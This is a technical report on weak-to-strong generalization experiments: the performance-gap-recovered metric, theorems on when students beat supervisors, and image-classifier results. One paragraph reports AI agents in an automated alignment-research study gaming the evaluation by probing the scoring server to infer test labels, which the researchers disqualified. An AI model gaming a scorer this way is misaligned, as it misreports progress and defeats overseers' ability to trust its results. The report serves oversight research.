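# Weak-to-strong experiments beyond text classification: vision, reward models, harmlessness and agents

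## The original experiment, its measure and its stated limits

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine-learning model trained on the answers of a less capable model becomes more accurate than that model. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), in which OpenAI researchers used small language models to supervise much larger ones, mostly on text classification. Other researchers have since applied the design to images, models of human preference, harmlessness training, written reasoning and agents that act in simulated environments.

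### Supervising a more capable system

Developers steer today's chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This needs raters who can tell good responses from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly. Humans would be weak supervisors of such a system, and it is unclear how a model trained on their judgements would behave in cases they cannot judge.

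Nobody could directly test human supervision of a superhuman system in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presents this as a simple analogy that researchers can study with existing models.

The large model might learn to reproduce the small model's answers, mistakes included, since that is what it is trained to do. Or it might infer the intended task from those answers and use its own greater ability to do it. The hope for the second outcome rests on pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of general text. If pretraining has already given the large model a good internal representation of the task, the small model only has to draw out (elicit) the right ability rather than teach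 the task.

### Three training runs

The design needs a dataset with known correct answers (the ground truth) and three rounds of finetuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.

1. The researchers finetune a small model on ground truth, using half of the dataset. This is the weak supervisor. They then have it predict answers for the other half, and those predictions are the weak labels.
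2. They finetune a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. Finetuning it with the ordinary loss and no further method goes by the name of naive finetuning.
3. They finetune a second copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at the task when its labels are right.

All three models then face the same test set, and the researchers score them against ground truth.

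On text tasks the weak labels were soft. Each label was the supervisor's probability that an answer is correct, such as 0.7, while a hard label would record only "correct". The student's training stopped at the point where it agreed best with weak labels on a separate validation set, so the choice of stopping point didn't use the true answers either.

Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. They turned every dataset into a two-way classification task. A multiple-choice question became several pairs of question and candidate answer, each labeled correct or incorrect. They balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. The models were base models (pretrained, with no assistant training) from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.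 In this literature, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of that family, not the model OpenAI released as GPT-2.

### Performance gap recovered

The measure that almost all later work has taken over is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In a hypothetical case where the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

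If the ceiling run went badly, perhaps because of a poorly chosen learning rate, and reached only 76%, the same student would have a PGR of 15/16, or about 0.94. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR would be 0.5. Anyone reading a high PGR should therefore look at the denominator first.

Some evidence suggests that the usual denominator of PGR, the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling, is too small. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports average accuracies over 12 pairs of models and 15 text tasks: 79.2% for supervisors, 82.5% for students and 86.3% for strong models trained on ground truth, which serve as the ceiling. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. But the supervisors were right on some questions that the ceiling models got wrong, and a model that combined the correct answers of both would reach 89.2%. With 89.2% as the ceiling, the same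 students recovered about a third of the gap.

PGR is also unreliable when the supervisor and ceiling scores are close together. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one supervisor, Mistral-7B, scored 0.894 on an ethics task, while the ceiling model, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.865, which makes PGR meaningless. A student that scored 0.88 would have done worse than its supervisor but still had a PGR of nearly 0.5, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. Small gaps also magnify noise. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a 500-question mathematics test on which one supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%. One question changes a score by 0.2 percentage points and PGR by more than 0.02. A rerun on a larger test set gave similar results, so the noise did not change the finding in that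 case.

PGR also doesn't show whether someone with a few true labels would do better to skip the weak supervisor and finetune the strong model on those labels directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a companion metric, the outperforming ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the few true labels by the error of the weakly supervised student. A ratio below 1 means that training on the true labels gave the lower error.

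In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept the three-run design and set nine AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. Some of what the agents tried had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer was usually right. Agents also worked out test labels by submitting both possible answers to the scoring server and checking which one raised the score. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries. The best legitimate method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with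 Anthropic's production training system brought no significant gain. A PGR near 1 is therefore specific to the dataset and pair of models, and by itself does not show where the improvement came from.

### What the text experiments found

With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of model sizes. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. These are results about models from 2023, but the basic effect has held up on open models since. EleutherAI, a research group that works in the open, had the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B and found positive PGR on all 21 text datasets where there was any gap to measure. (Its scores were areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so its PGR values are not directly comparable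 with those that Burns and colleagues computed from accuracy.)

Half the gap remains unrecovered, partly because the student imitates the weak supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would copy every error and score a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw a similar effect in their short training runs. Median PGR on the text tasks would have been about 15 percentage points higher if they had stopped training when true accuracy peaked, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels.

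Their remedy was an added loss term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions when these differ from the weak labels:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here x is an input, f(x) is the student's current probability that the label is "correct", and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's soft label. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The first term is therefore ordinary training on weak labels. The second term trains the student on its own prediction, rounded to a hard label f̂_t(x) that is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the second term counts. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

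The two terms together amount to training on a blended target. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the student's prediction is above the threshold and counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The confidence loss therefore keeps the student near 0.8, whereas naive finetuning would pull it down towards 0.3.

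Burns and colleagues set the threshold t separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fell above it. This relies on the classes being balanced, which the researchers had ensured but which may not hold elsewhere. They note that this way of setting t is practical only for tasks with few classes.

With the confidence loss, a GPT-4 student trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered nearly 80% of the gap, which put it close to GPT-3.5. The gain was even larger with the smallest supervisor, where median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and it sometimes lowered the score when supervisor and student were close in size. EleutherAI's replication used models in this less favourable size range. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average effect gave a p-value of .135,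 which is weak evidence for any benefit at that scale.

Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, which passes supervision through models of intermediate strength. A small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels fresh data for the next, and so on up to the final student. Alignment researchers had already proposed that humans might align a system only slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to help align the next. In the 2023 experiments, bootstrapping helped on chess puzzles, brought only small improvements on text and did not improve models of human preference.

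### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways their setup differs from human supervision of a superhuman system. Both may make their results look better than they should.

The first is that copying a supervisor's labels, errors included, may be easier for future systems than it was for the student models of 2023, and such copying would undermine weak-to-strong generalization. Future systems will probably have learned a great deal about how humans think and what they get wrong, since human text makes up so much of their training data. The 2023 students had no comparable experience of small language models and were rather bad at copying their mistakes. When the researchers made copying trivial by writing the weak label into the prompt, average PGR under naive finetuning fell to practically zero.

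The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text was written by humans and very likely contained questions much like those in the test. For example, one of the 22 datasets consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly included similar ones. The abilities needed to answer them may be artificially easy to elicit. No human has a superhuman system's most important abilities, so they may never appear in its pretraining text and could therefore be harder to elicit.

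Both warnings apply mainly to the text results, but the paper also went beyond text classification. Besides the chess puzzles, it included experiments on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models (models that predict which of two responses people prefer), where naive finetuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap. An appendix described an image experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised students not previously trained on classification labels. A later experiment is therefore not new merely because its data are not text.

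### Four questions for every extension

Four questions help distinguish a new test from a repetition. They were written for this report, but they draw partly on Burns and colleagues' demand that researchers list how a setup differs from the problem it stands for.

In the text experiments, the student trained only on weak labels. Ground truth can also enter an experiment indirectly, for example through the choice of when to stop training, the filtering of examples, or text written by a stronger model. The researchers checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, but as a safeguard they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The supervisor was trained on ground truth by design, because it represents a human who is supposed to have some knowledge of the task.

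If the student plausibly held the knowledge beforehand, the experiment is about elicitation, and a high PGR is less surprising. This is mostly the case for the text tasks, since on many of them the largest models did about as well from five worked examples in a prompt as from finetuning. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from hundreds of pretraining snapshots of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged only as pretraining went on. However, elicitation does not explain everything the student gets right. In *Great Models Think Alike*, students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model trained on ground truth got wrong, and the likeliest source of those answers is the supervisor.

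An extension reveals more about supervising superhuman systems if it removes or alters a named difference between the original experiment and that problem. One that moves to a new kind of data but leaves easy imitation and pretraining leakage unchanged is useful evidence that the effect is widespread. However, it adds little to what the text results showed about supervising such systems. The AlexNet experiment does better because its students' pretraining included no labels that could leak.

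The 2023 experiment could have produced a negative result. Burns and colleagues had no guarantee that any student would beat its supervisor, and they reported the poor preference results alongside the good text ones. A later experiment is a weaker test of the original finding if it has no ceiling run or no measurement of the student before training. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares a student with its supervisor, and a large model may already outperform a small one without any finetuning. On the chess puzzles, some students of very weak supervisors scored lower after training than the same model had before it.

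## When a student should be expected to beat its supervisor

We learn little from a positive result on a new kind of data if theory already predicts it for every kind. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems about when a student should beat its supervisor. Their assumptions concern the features available to the student and the errors it can reproduce, so the theorems apply to photographs or molecules as much as to sentences.

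### Disagreement as a measure of gain

The clearest of these theorems comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It deals with regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, and it measures the distance between two functions by their average squared difference over the inputs:

$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

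Let $f^*$ be the true function, $f_w$ the supervisor and $f_s$ the student after training on weak labels. Then

$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is Charikar and colleagues' term for the disagreement between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit after training is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

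The theorem allows any function as the supervisor but restricts the student. The student's representation (the features it learned in pretraining) stays fixed, and training only chooses a function on top of those features. The available functions must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. Linear functions form such a set, so the theorem covers the common practice of training only a network's last linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and training must find the member closest to the supervisor.

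The proof treats training as a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane.

1. The student $f_s$ is the point of the set nearest to the supervisor $f_w$, because that distance is what training minimises.
2. Take a small step from the student towards the truth, to $f_s + t(f^* - f_s)$ with t between 0 and 1. Student and truth both lie in the convex set, so the new point does as well. It therefore cannot be nearer to the supervisor than $f_s$ is.
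3. The step changes the distance to the supervisor by $2t\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_s)(f_s-f_w)] + t^2 d(f_s,f^*)$, and this change cannot be negative. For very small t the second term is negligible next to the first, so the expectation in the first term cannot be negative either.
4. Splitting $f^*-f_w$ into $(f^*-f_s)+(f_s-f_w)$ and squaring gives

$$d(f_w,f^*) = d(f_s,f^*) + d(f_s,f_w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-f_s)(f_s-f_w)\big]$$

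The last term is zero or more, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. Moving the misfit to the other side gives the theorem.

As a toy example of the projection, suppose there are two inputs, the right answer to both is 2, and the student can only give the same answer to both. If the supervisor answers 1 and 4, the student gets closest to it by answering 2.5 twice. Using mean squared error, the supervisor's error is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, the misfit between student and supervisor is 2.25, and the student's error is 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. But if the supervisor answers 3 to both inputs, the student can copy it perfectly, so the misfit is 0 and the student's error is the same as the supervisor's.

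Charikar and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated tasks, where the gain was almost equal to the misfit. They found much the same pattern when small transformers supervised a larger one in predicting physical properties of molecules, and again in predicting scores for school essays and French reviews of public services. So by May 2024, weak-to-strong gains outside text had been both predicted and observed.

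The molecular data also show where the simple formula fails. If the truth is only near the student's set, or the student is trained on a limited sample, the bound has extra error terms. These shrink as the student's features improve and the sample grows, but they can be large. On one of the molecular datasets, supervisor error minus misfit was −0.89 for the largest supervisor, though a squared error can't be negative. The student's actual error was 1.39.

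A student that disagrees with its supervisor can also be less accurate. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the poorer representation became the student, the misfit between the two measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened with an eight-layer student and a two-layer supervisor when both had too little pretraining data, because the simpler network learned better features. In this theory, a model is strong if its representation is good, and a larger model doesn't always have the better one.

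### Classification and the limits found in 2025

Most weak-to-strong experiments train classifiers with a cross-entropy loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a broad family of losses called Bregman divergences. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the model being trained. The inequality has the same form, with KL divergence in place of squared difference.

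However, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the proof requires the student's prediction to come first, whereas ordinary training puts the weak label first. The order matters a lot when the supervisor is unsure. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.99, the divergence is about 1.61 in the ordinary order and about 0.64 in the reverse order. Ordinary training therefore pulls a confident student harder towards an unsure supervisor, and Burns and colleagues meant their confidence loss to resist this pull.

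Convexity is also a problem, because the usual final layer for two-way classification is a logistic classifier, and the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted average of k logistic classifiers, which leaves an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. In their experiments, k = 100 was enough for the gain to follow the misfit. The 2023 experiments used neither the reversed loss nor such averages, and finetuning also changed the student's representation, so the theorem gives a reason to expect a gain in them but doesn't guarantee one.

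For the ordinary order of the loss, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that works in both directions:

$$\big|\,d(f^*,f_s) - d(f^*,f_w)\,\big| \le C\sqrt{d(f_w,f_s)}$$

Here d is the average KL divergence, which measures the disagreement between student and supervisor, and C is a positive constant. The student can outperform its supervisor by at most C times the square root of d. It may also do worse by up to the same amount, so the bound does not guarantee any gain. A large gain requires large disagreement, but training minimises disagreement. Without a value for C, we cannot use the bound to predict PGR for a particular pair of models.

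A companion theorem similarly limits the student's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor ends up badly calibrated too.

### Why a student might fail to copy an error

The misfit theorem assumes that the student fails to copy its supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how this can happen. In its main example, the supervisor is a rule much cruder than a language model. The rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label.

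A student trained on these labels may correctly classify reviews that the rule got wrong, which Lang and colleagues call pseudo-label correction. It may also do well on reviews that the rule left unlabeled, which they call coverage expansion. Neither is certain, because a classifier that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then fits the weak labels perfectly, reproduces every error and has no basis for classifying the unlabeled reviews.

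A classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning, cannot copy the rule so easily. For example, the rule gives a negative label to a glowing review of a film with a horrible villain, but the right label to paraphrases of the review that happen to contain "incredible". SentenceBERT gives all of these versions similar vectors. To copy the error, the student would also have to get the correctly labeled paraphrases wrong, and training on the weak labels penalises that.

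The formal argument needs two conditions. The student must be robust, meaning that it gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours (here, their paraphrases). The data must also have a property called expansion, which links correctly labeled examples to wrongly labeled ones. If the expansion parameter c is 0.8, a sizeable group that makes up 10% of the correctly labeled examples has neighbours among more than 8% of the wrongly labeled ones. For a perfectly robust student that fits the weak labels closely enough, and a class of examples on which the supervisor's error rate is α, the bound is

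$$\text{student's error} \le \text{student's disagreement with the weak labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

When c is 0, the bound is the sum of the two sources of error, which holds for any student. As c rises, the bound falls and can drop well below α, in which case the student has provably corrected some of its supervisor's errors.

On real film reviews, the student corrected many of the rule's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered. For these, Lang and colleagues measured c at 0.85, a tighter version of the bound gave 5%, and the student's error was 4% in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, c was only 0.50 and the bound was 37%. The student's error in the worst run was 35%, slightly higher than the rule's. On reviews without any weak label, the student's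 worst errors were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

The measured values of c are probably somewhat too high, because the theorem requires the worst case over all the classifiers that the student could become, and the researchers could only try a sample of them. But c matched the outcome in each class, which suggests that the argument is at least partly right. Accuracy alone would not have been enough to predict which groups of errors the student could correct, since that also depends on how those errors are distributed among the supervisor's correct answers.

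### What pretraining contributes

All of these results take the student's features as given. Two papers from May 2026 model how pretraining helps a student find the right ones.

The study of Pythia and OLMo snapshots by Yao and colleagues also contains a mathematical model. The right answer depends only on the input's component along one direction in a d-dimensional space, and the student has to find that direction. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, stands in for pretraining.

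A strong model that starts from a random direction fails to learn even from ground truth, because in a high-dimensional space that direction is almost at right angles to the true one. The functions in this setup have no linear or quadratic trend, so at that angle the training signal is too weak to overcome the noise if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the true direction, training on weak labels moves it closer, until its error reaches a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias and the step size.

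The guarantee holds only if the direction found in pretraining is relevant to the task. For three example functions, the student must start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, although simulated students succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees. The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it directly with the supervisor's. The student can learn the supervisor's function here, so with enough training it should end up matching the supervisor. Simulated students with a good start overtook their supervisor early on, then slowly lost the advantage. Experiments on language models, some of which used preference data, have shown the same kind of overfitting.

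The other paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), studies a reward model whose score is a sum of parts, one for each task. Each part depends on one direction, which pretraining has narrowed down to a small subspace but not found. The paper proves that a student trained on a weak supervisor's scores can find the direction for the supervised task, and that the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the subspace, not the whole input space. This makes precise the idea that weak labels elicit an ability, because pretraining has already done most of the search for the direction.

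On the supervised task, the supervisor's error limits how closely the student can align with the true direction. The student surpasses the supervisor by keeping its features for other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had. PGR would not capture this advantage, because it compares the two models on the same task. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and subspaces of 128, the successful neurons for the supervised task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, while those for the other task stayed near 1. The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network and requires the target function to be symmetric about zero. Awano and Suzuki tested the result only on synthetic data.

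Neither paper shows that pretraining is necessary in every case. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor when both are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and never trained. Yao and colleagues (2026) accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to large language models. A weak-to-strong gain therefore does not prove that pretraining supplied the relevant ability.

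### Random errors and errors the student can reproduce

Errors that a student can copy are central to the theory, and Burns and colleagues had already tested their effect in 2023 by comparing supervisors of equal accuracy that made different kinds of errors. Students largely removed random errors but copied the ones they could reproduce.

Suppose one supervisor gives the wrong label to a random 30% of examples. Nothing in an example shows whether its label is wrong, so the best prediction of the label is the correct answer. A student that doesn't memorise individual examples will therefore learn to answer correctly, even though it agrees with its supervisor only 70% of the time. Now suppose another supervisor mislabels every question that contains a negation and no others, and that these questions also make up 30% of examples. The best prediction of this supervisor's labels includes its errors,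 so a student that can recognise negation will learn them.

Small language models fall somewhere between these two supervisors. Burns and colleagues describe the models' errors as dependent on the example, which makes them much harder to remove than uniform noise.

The experiment that put the weak label in the prompt made copying as easy as possible. Average PGR was 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss, which had worked best on text, was therefore nearly useless when the student could read its supervisor's answer. The misfit theorem leads to a similar conclusion for regression. If the student's inputs include the supervisor's answer, the supervisor's function lies inside the set the student can reach. The nearest point in that set is the supervisor itself, so both the misfit and the guaranteed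 gain are zero. A future system would have to predict a human supervisor's judgement, which is harder than reading it, so the prompt experiment describes a worst case.

### Which changes of setting would be real tests

Theory gives reason to expect a positive PGR on images or molecules, as on text, if the student's features already make the task easy and the supervisor's errors are hard to reproduce. The theorems mostly don't predict the size of the gain, but an experiment that changes only the kind of data can measure it. The misfit theorem allows any supervisor, including one trained on different data from the student's. The difference in training data matters if unfamiliar data cause the supervisor to make systematic errors that the student can learn.

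An experiment is a much stronger test if the student can predict the supervisor's judgements, for instance because it saw many of them in pretraining. A high PGR would then be surprising, since the student could easily reduce its training loss by copying the supervisor's errors.

Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class and that its errors have correctly labeled examples nearby. A supervisor that knows nothing about a whole subject would test the argument about neighbours, because it may be wrong throughout that subject and leave the student no correct labels there to generalise from. Removing a subject from the student's pretraining would test the student's role in the theory, because the student could no longer rely on features learned from that subject.

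Experiments in which a model writes answers or takes actions also depart from the theory. The misfit theorem compares the errors of student and supervisor on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. But an agent's choices determine which situations it meets next, so a student that acts differently from its supervisor may soon reach situations that the weak labels never covered. Neither the misfit theorem nor the argument about neighbours guarantees that the student will still beat its supervisor there.

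## Image classifiers

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet as the only weak supervisor for two students on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. This test is smaller than those on text, but it removes pretraining leakage, which the text experiments could not do.

### AlexNet and students pretrained without labels

AlexNet classifies 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. Its students were two more modern networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO. This method trains a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. It needs a great many pictures but no labels.

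Burns and colleagues froze both networks and trained only a linear probe on top of each. A linear probe is a single linear layer that maps a network's features to a category. They trained the probes on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and tested them on the other 10,000. The ceiling for each network was the same kind of probe trained on the true labels.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
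|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet. The vision transformer scored higher but recovered less of its gap, because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

GPT-4 had very likely seen questions like those in its tests during pretraining, but the DINO students were pretrained without category names. Their features can separate a beagle from a basset hound because the two look different, though nothing in pretraining marked this difference as important. Burns and colleagues describe this knowledge of the task as only latent. The students still recovered about half of the gap, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on pretraining leakage.

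This experiment can't measure how much leakage helped the text models, because the data, the number of classes, the architecture and the training method all differ between the text tasks and ImageNet. Measuring this directly would require two copies of one network, one pretrained with labels and one without, trained under the same supervisor. Even without labels, some human judgement about categories may reach a network, because people chose ImageNet's photographs to show particular kinds of object.

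The other difference from the real problem, how easily the student can imitate its supervisor's mistakes, remains in full. DINO features are not trained to predict AlexNet's mistakes, and a linear layer on top of them has little capacity to learn them. The setup is also close to the one the misfit theorem covers, so a gain is unsurprising if the features suit the task.

More labeled images would probably raise the ceilings, since each probe trained on only about 40 per category (40,000 images for 1,000 categories). We can't tell whether the weakly supervised student would improve as much. The ResNet-50 probe trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. OpenAI released the code, and *Co-Supervised Learning* builds on it, replacing the single supervisor with a hierarchical mixture of experts.

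### The adaptive loss in *Vision Superalignment*

A much larger set of image experiments followed two months later. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, tried weak supervisors on CIFAR-100 (60,000 tiny pictures in 100 categories), on ImageNet, on photographs of plant and animal species from iNaturalist, and on tasks with very few examples or deliberately wrong labels. Their method is a variant of the confidence loss. The original gives the student's own prediction a fixed weight α, whereas the variant computes a new weight β for every image:

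$$L_{\text{AC}} = (1-\beta)\cdot \text{CE}(f, f_w) + \beta\cdot \text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

$$\beta = \frac{e^{\text{CE}(f,\hat f)}}{e^{\text{CE}(f,\hat f)} + e^{\text{CE}(f,\hat f_w)}}$$

As before, f is the student's prediction, f_w is the supervisor's soft label, and hats mark their hard versions. Guo and colleagues want the student to rely more on its own predictions when it is confident, and they measure confidence by how close its soft prediction is to its hard one.

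The printed formula does the opposite, which a few lines of algebra make plain.

1. Let p_own be the probability that the student gives to its own favourite class, and p_sup the probability that it gives to the supervisor's class.
2. Cross-entropy against a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability for that class. So CE(f, f̂) is −log p_own, and CE(f, f̂_w) is −log p_sup.
3. Exponentiating turns these into 1/p_own and 1/p_sup.
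4. Multiplying top and bottom of the fraction by p_own · p_sup leaves

$$\beta = \frac{p_{\text{sup}}}{p_{\text{own}} + p_{\text{sup}}}$$

If the student gives a probability of 0.90 to its predicted class and 0.05 to the supervisor's, β is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and the supervisor's label gets 95% of the weight. If those probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, β rises to 0.43. The student's prediction therefore gets more weight when the student is less confident in it. β can never exceed 0.5, because no class has a higher probability than the one the student predicts.

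A missing minus sign in the exponents would explain this. With it restored, β becomes p_own/(p_own + p_sup), which is 0.95 for the confident student and 0.57 for the hesitant one, as the paper's description requires. The experiments may well have used the corrected version, in which case the error is only in the printed formula and doesn't affect the results. The paper's analysis of β doesn't show which version was used. It reports that β is 0.5 for more and more images as the student comes to agree with the supervisor during training, but both versions give 0.5 whenever the two agree, because p_own and p_sup are then equal. Anyone who reuses the loss should check which version their code implements.

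Raising the temperature also reduces the difference between the two versions, because it flattens the probabilities that enter the formula and pushes β towards 0.5 in both. At a high temperature, the adaptive loss is therefore close to the original confidence loss with α fixed at 0.5.

### Runs with true labels and runs without them

The abstract of *Vision Superalignment* states that weakly supervised students did better than strong models finetuned on the whole dataset, which would mean a PGR above 1. This claim is based on runs in which the student trained on both the true labels and the supervisor's predictions.

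In those runs, the adaptive loss beat training on true labels alone for all 11 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, by between 0.55 and 2.06 percentage points. On ImageNet, it raised one student's accuracy from 83.53% to 83.86%. Plain knowledge distillation, which trains one model to match another's soft predictions, also beat training on true labels alone for nine of the 11 CIFAR-100 pairs, so the gains are not specific to the adaptive loss.

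Soft predictions probably help here because they contain information that a true label lacks. A label records only that a picture shows a leopard, while even a mediocre classifier's prediction may record that the picture looks a good deal like a jaguar and not at all like a bus. This is useful for training image classifiers, but it has little to do with supervising a system whose work nobody can check, because the student had a correct answer for every training image.

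Guo and colleagues also ran students on the supervisor's predictions alone, and these runs do match the design of 2023. They report accuracies and not PGR, but their figures are enough to work it out. The supervisor ShuffleNet-V1 scored 72.40% on CIFAR-100, the student reached 78.48% with the adaptive loss, and the same student network scored 79.90% when it trained on true labels. The student gained 6.08 of a possible 7.50 points, so PGR is 0.81. Plain distillation reached 77.92%, which gives 0.74. The same calculation for all seven pairs gives the following:

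| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR, plain distillation | PGR, original confidence loss | PGR, adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, 72.40% | ResNet32×4 | 79.90% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| ShuffleNet-V1, 72.40% | WRN-40-2 | 77.20% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ShuffleNet-V2, 74.44% | ResNet32×4 | 79.90% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| MobileNet-V2, 66.85% | VGG13 | 75.26% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
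| MobileNet-V2, 66.85% | ResNet50 | 80.43% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| ResNet50, 80.36% (ImageNet) | ViT-B | 83.53% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| ResNet101, 67.42% (iNaturalist) | ViT-B | 75.28% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Without the true labels, no student reached its ceiling, so the claim of beating full finetuning doesn't hold in this setting. Most of the recovery came from plain distillation. The adaptive loss added between 0.04 and 0.14 to PGR, and it beat the original confidence loss by less than half a percentage point of accuracy in every row.

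With plain distillation, PGR was lowest for the pair with the widest gap, MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50. This pair was also the hardest in the runs with true labels. Adding the weak supervisor's predictions through plain distillation lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, even though every training image had its correct label. The two confidence losses avoided this drop and produced small gains.

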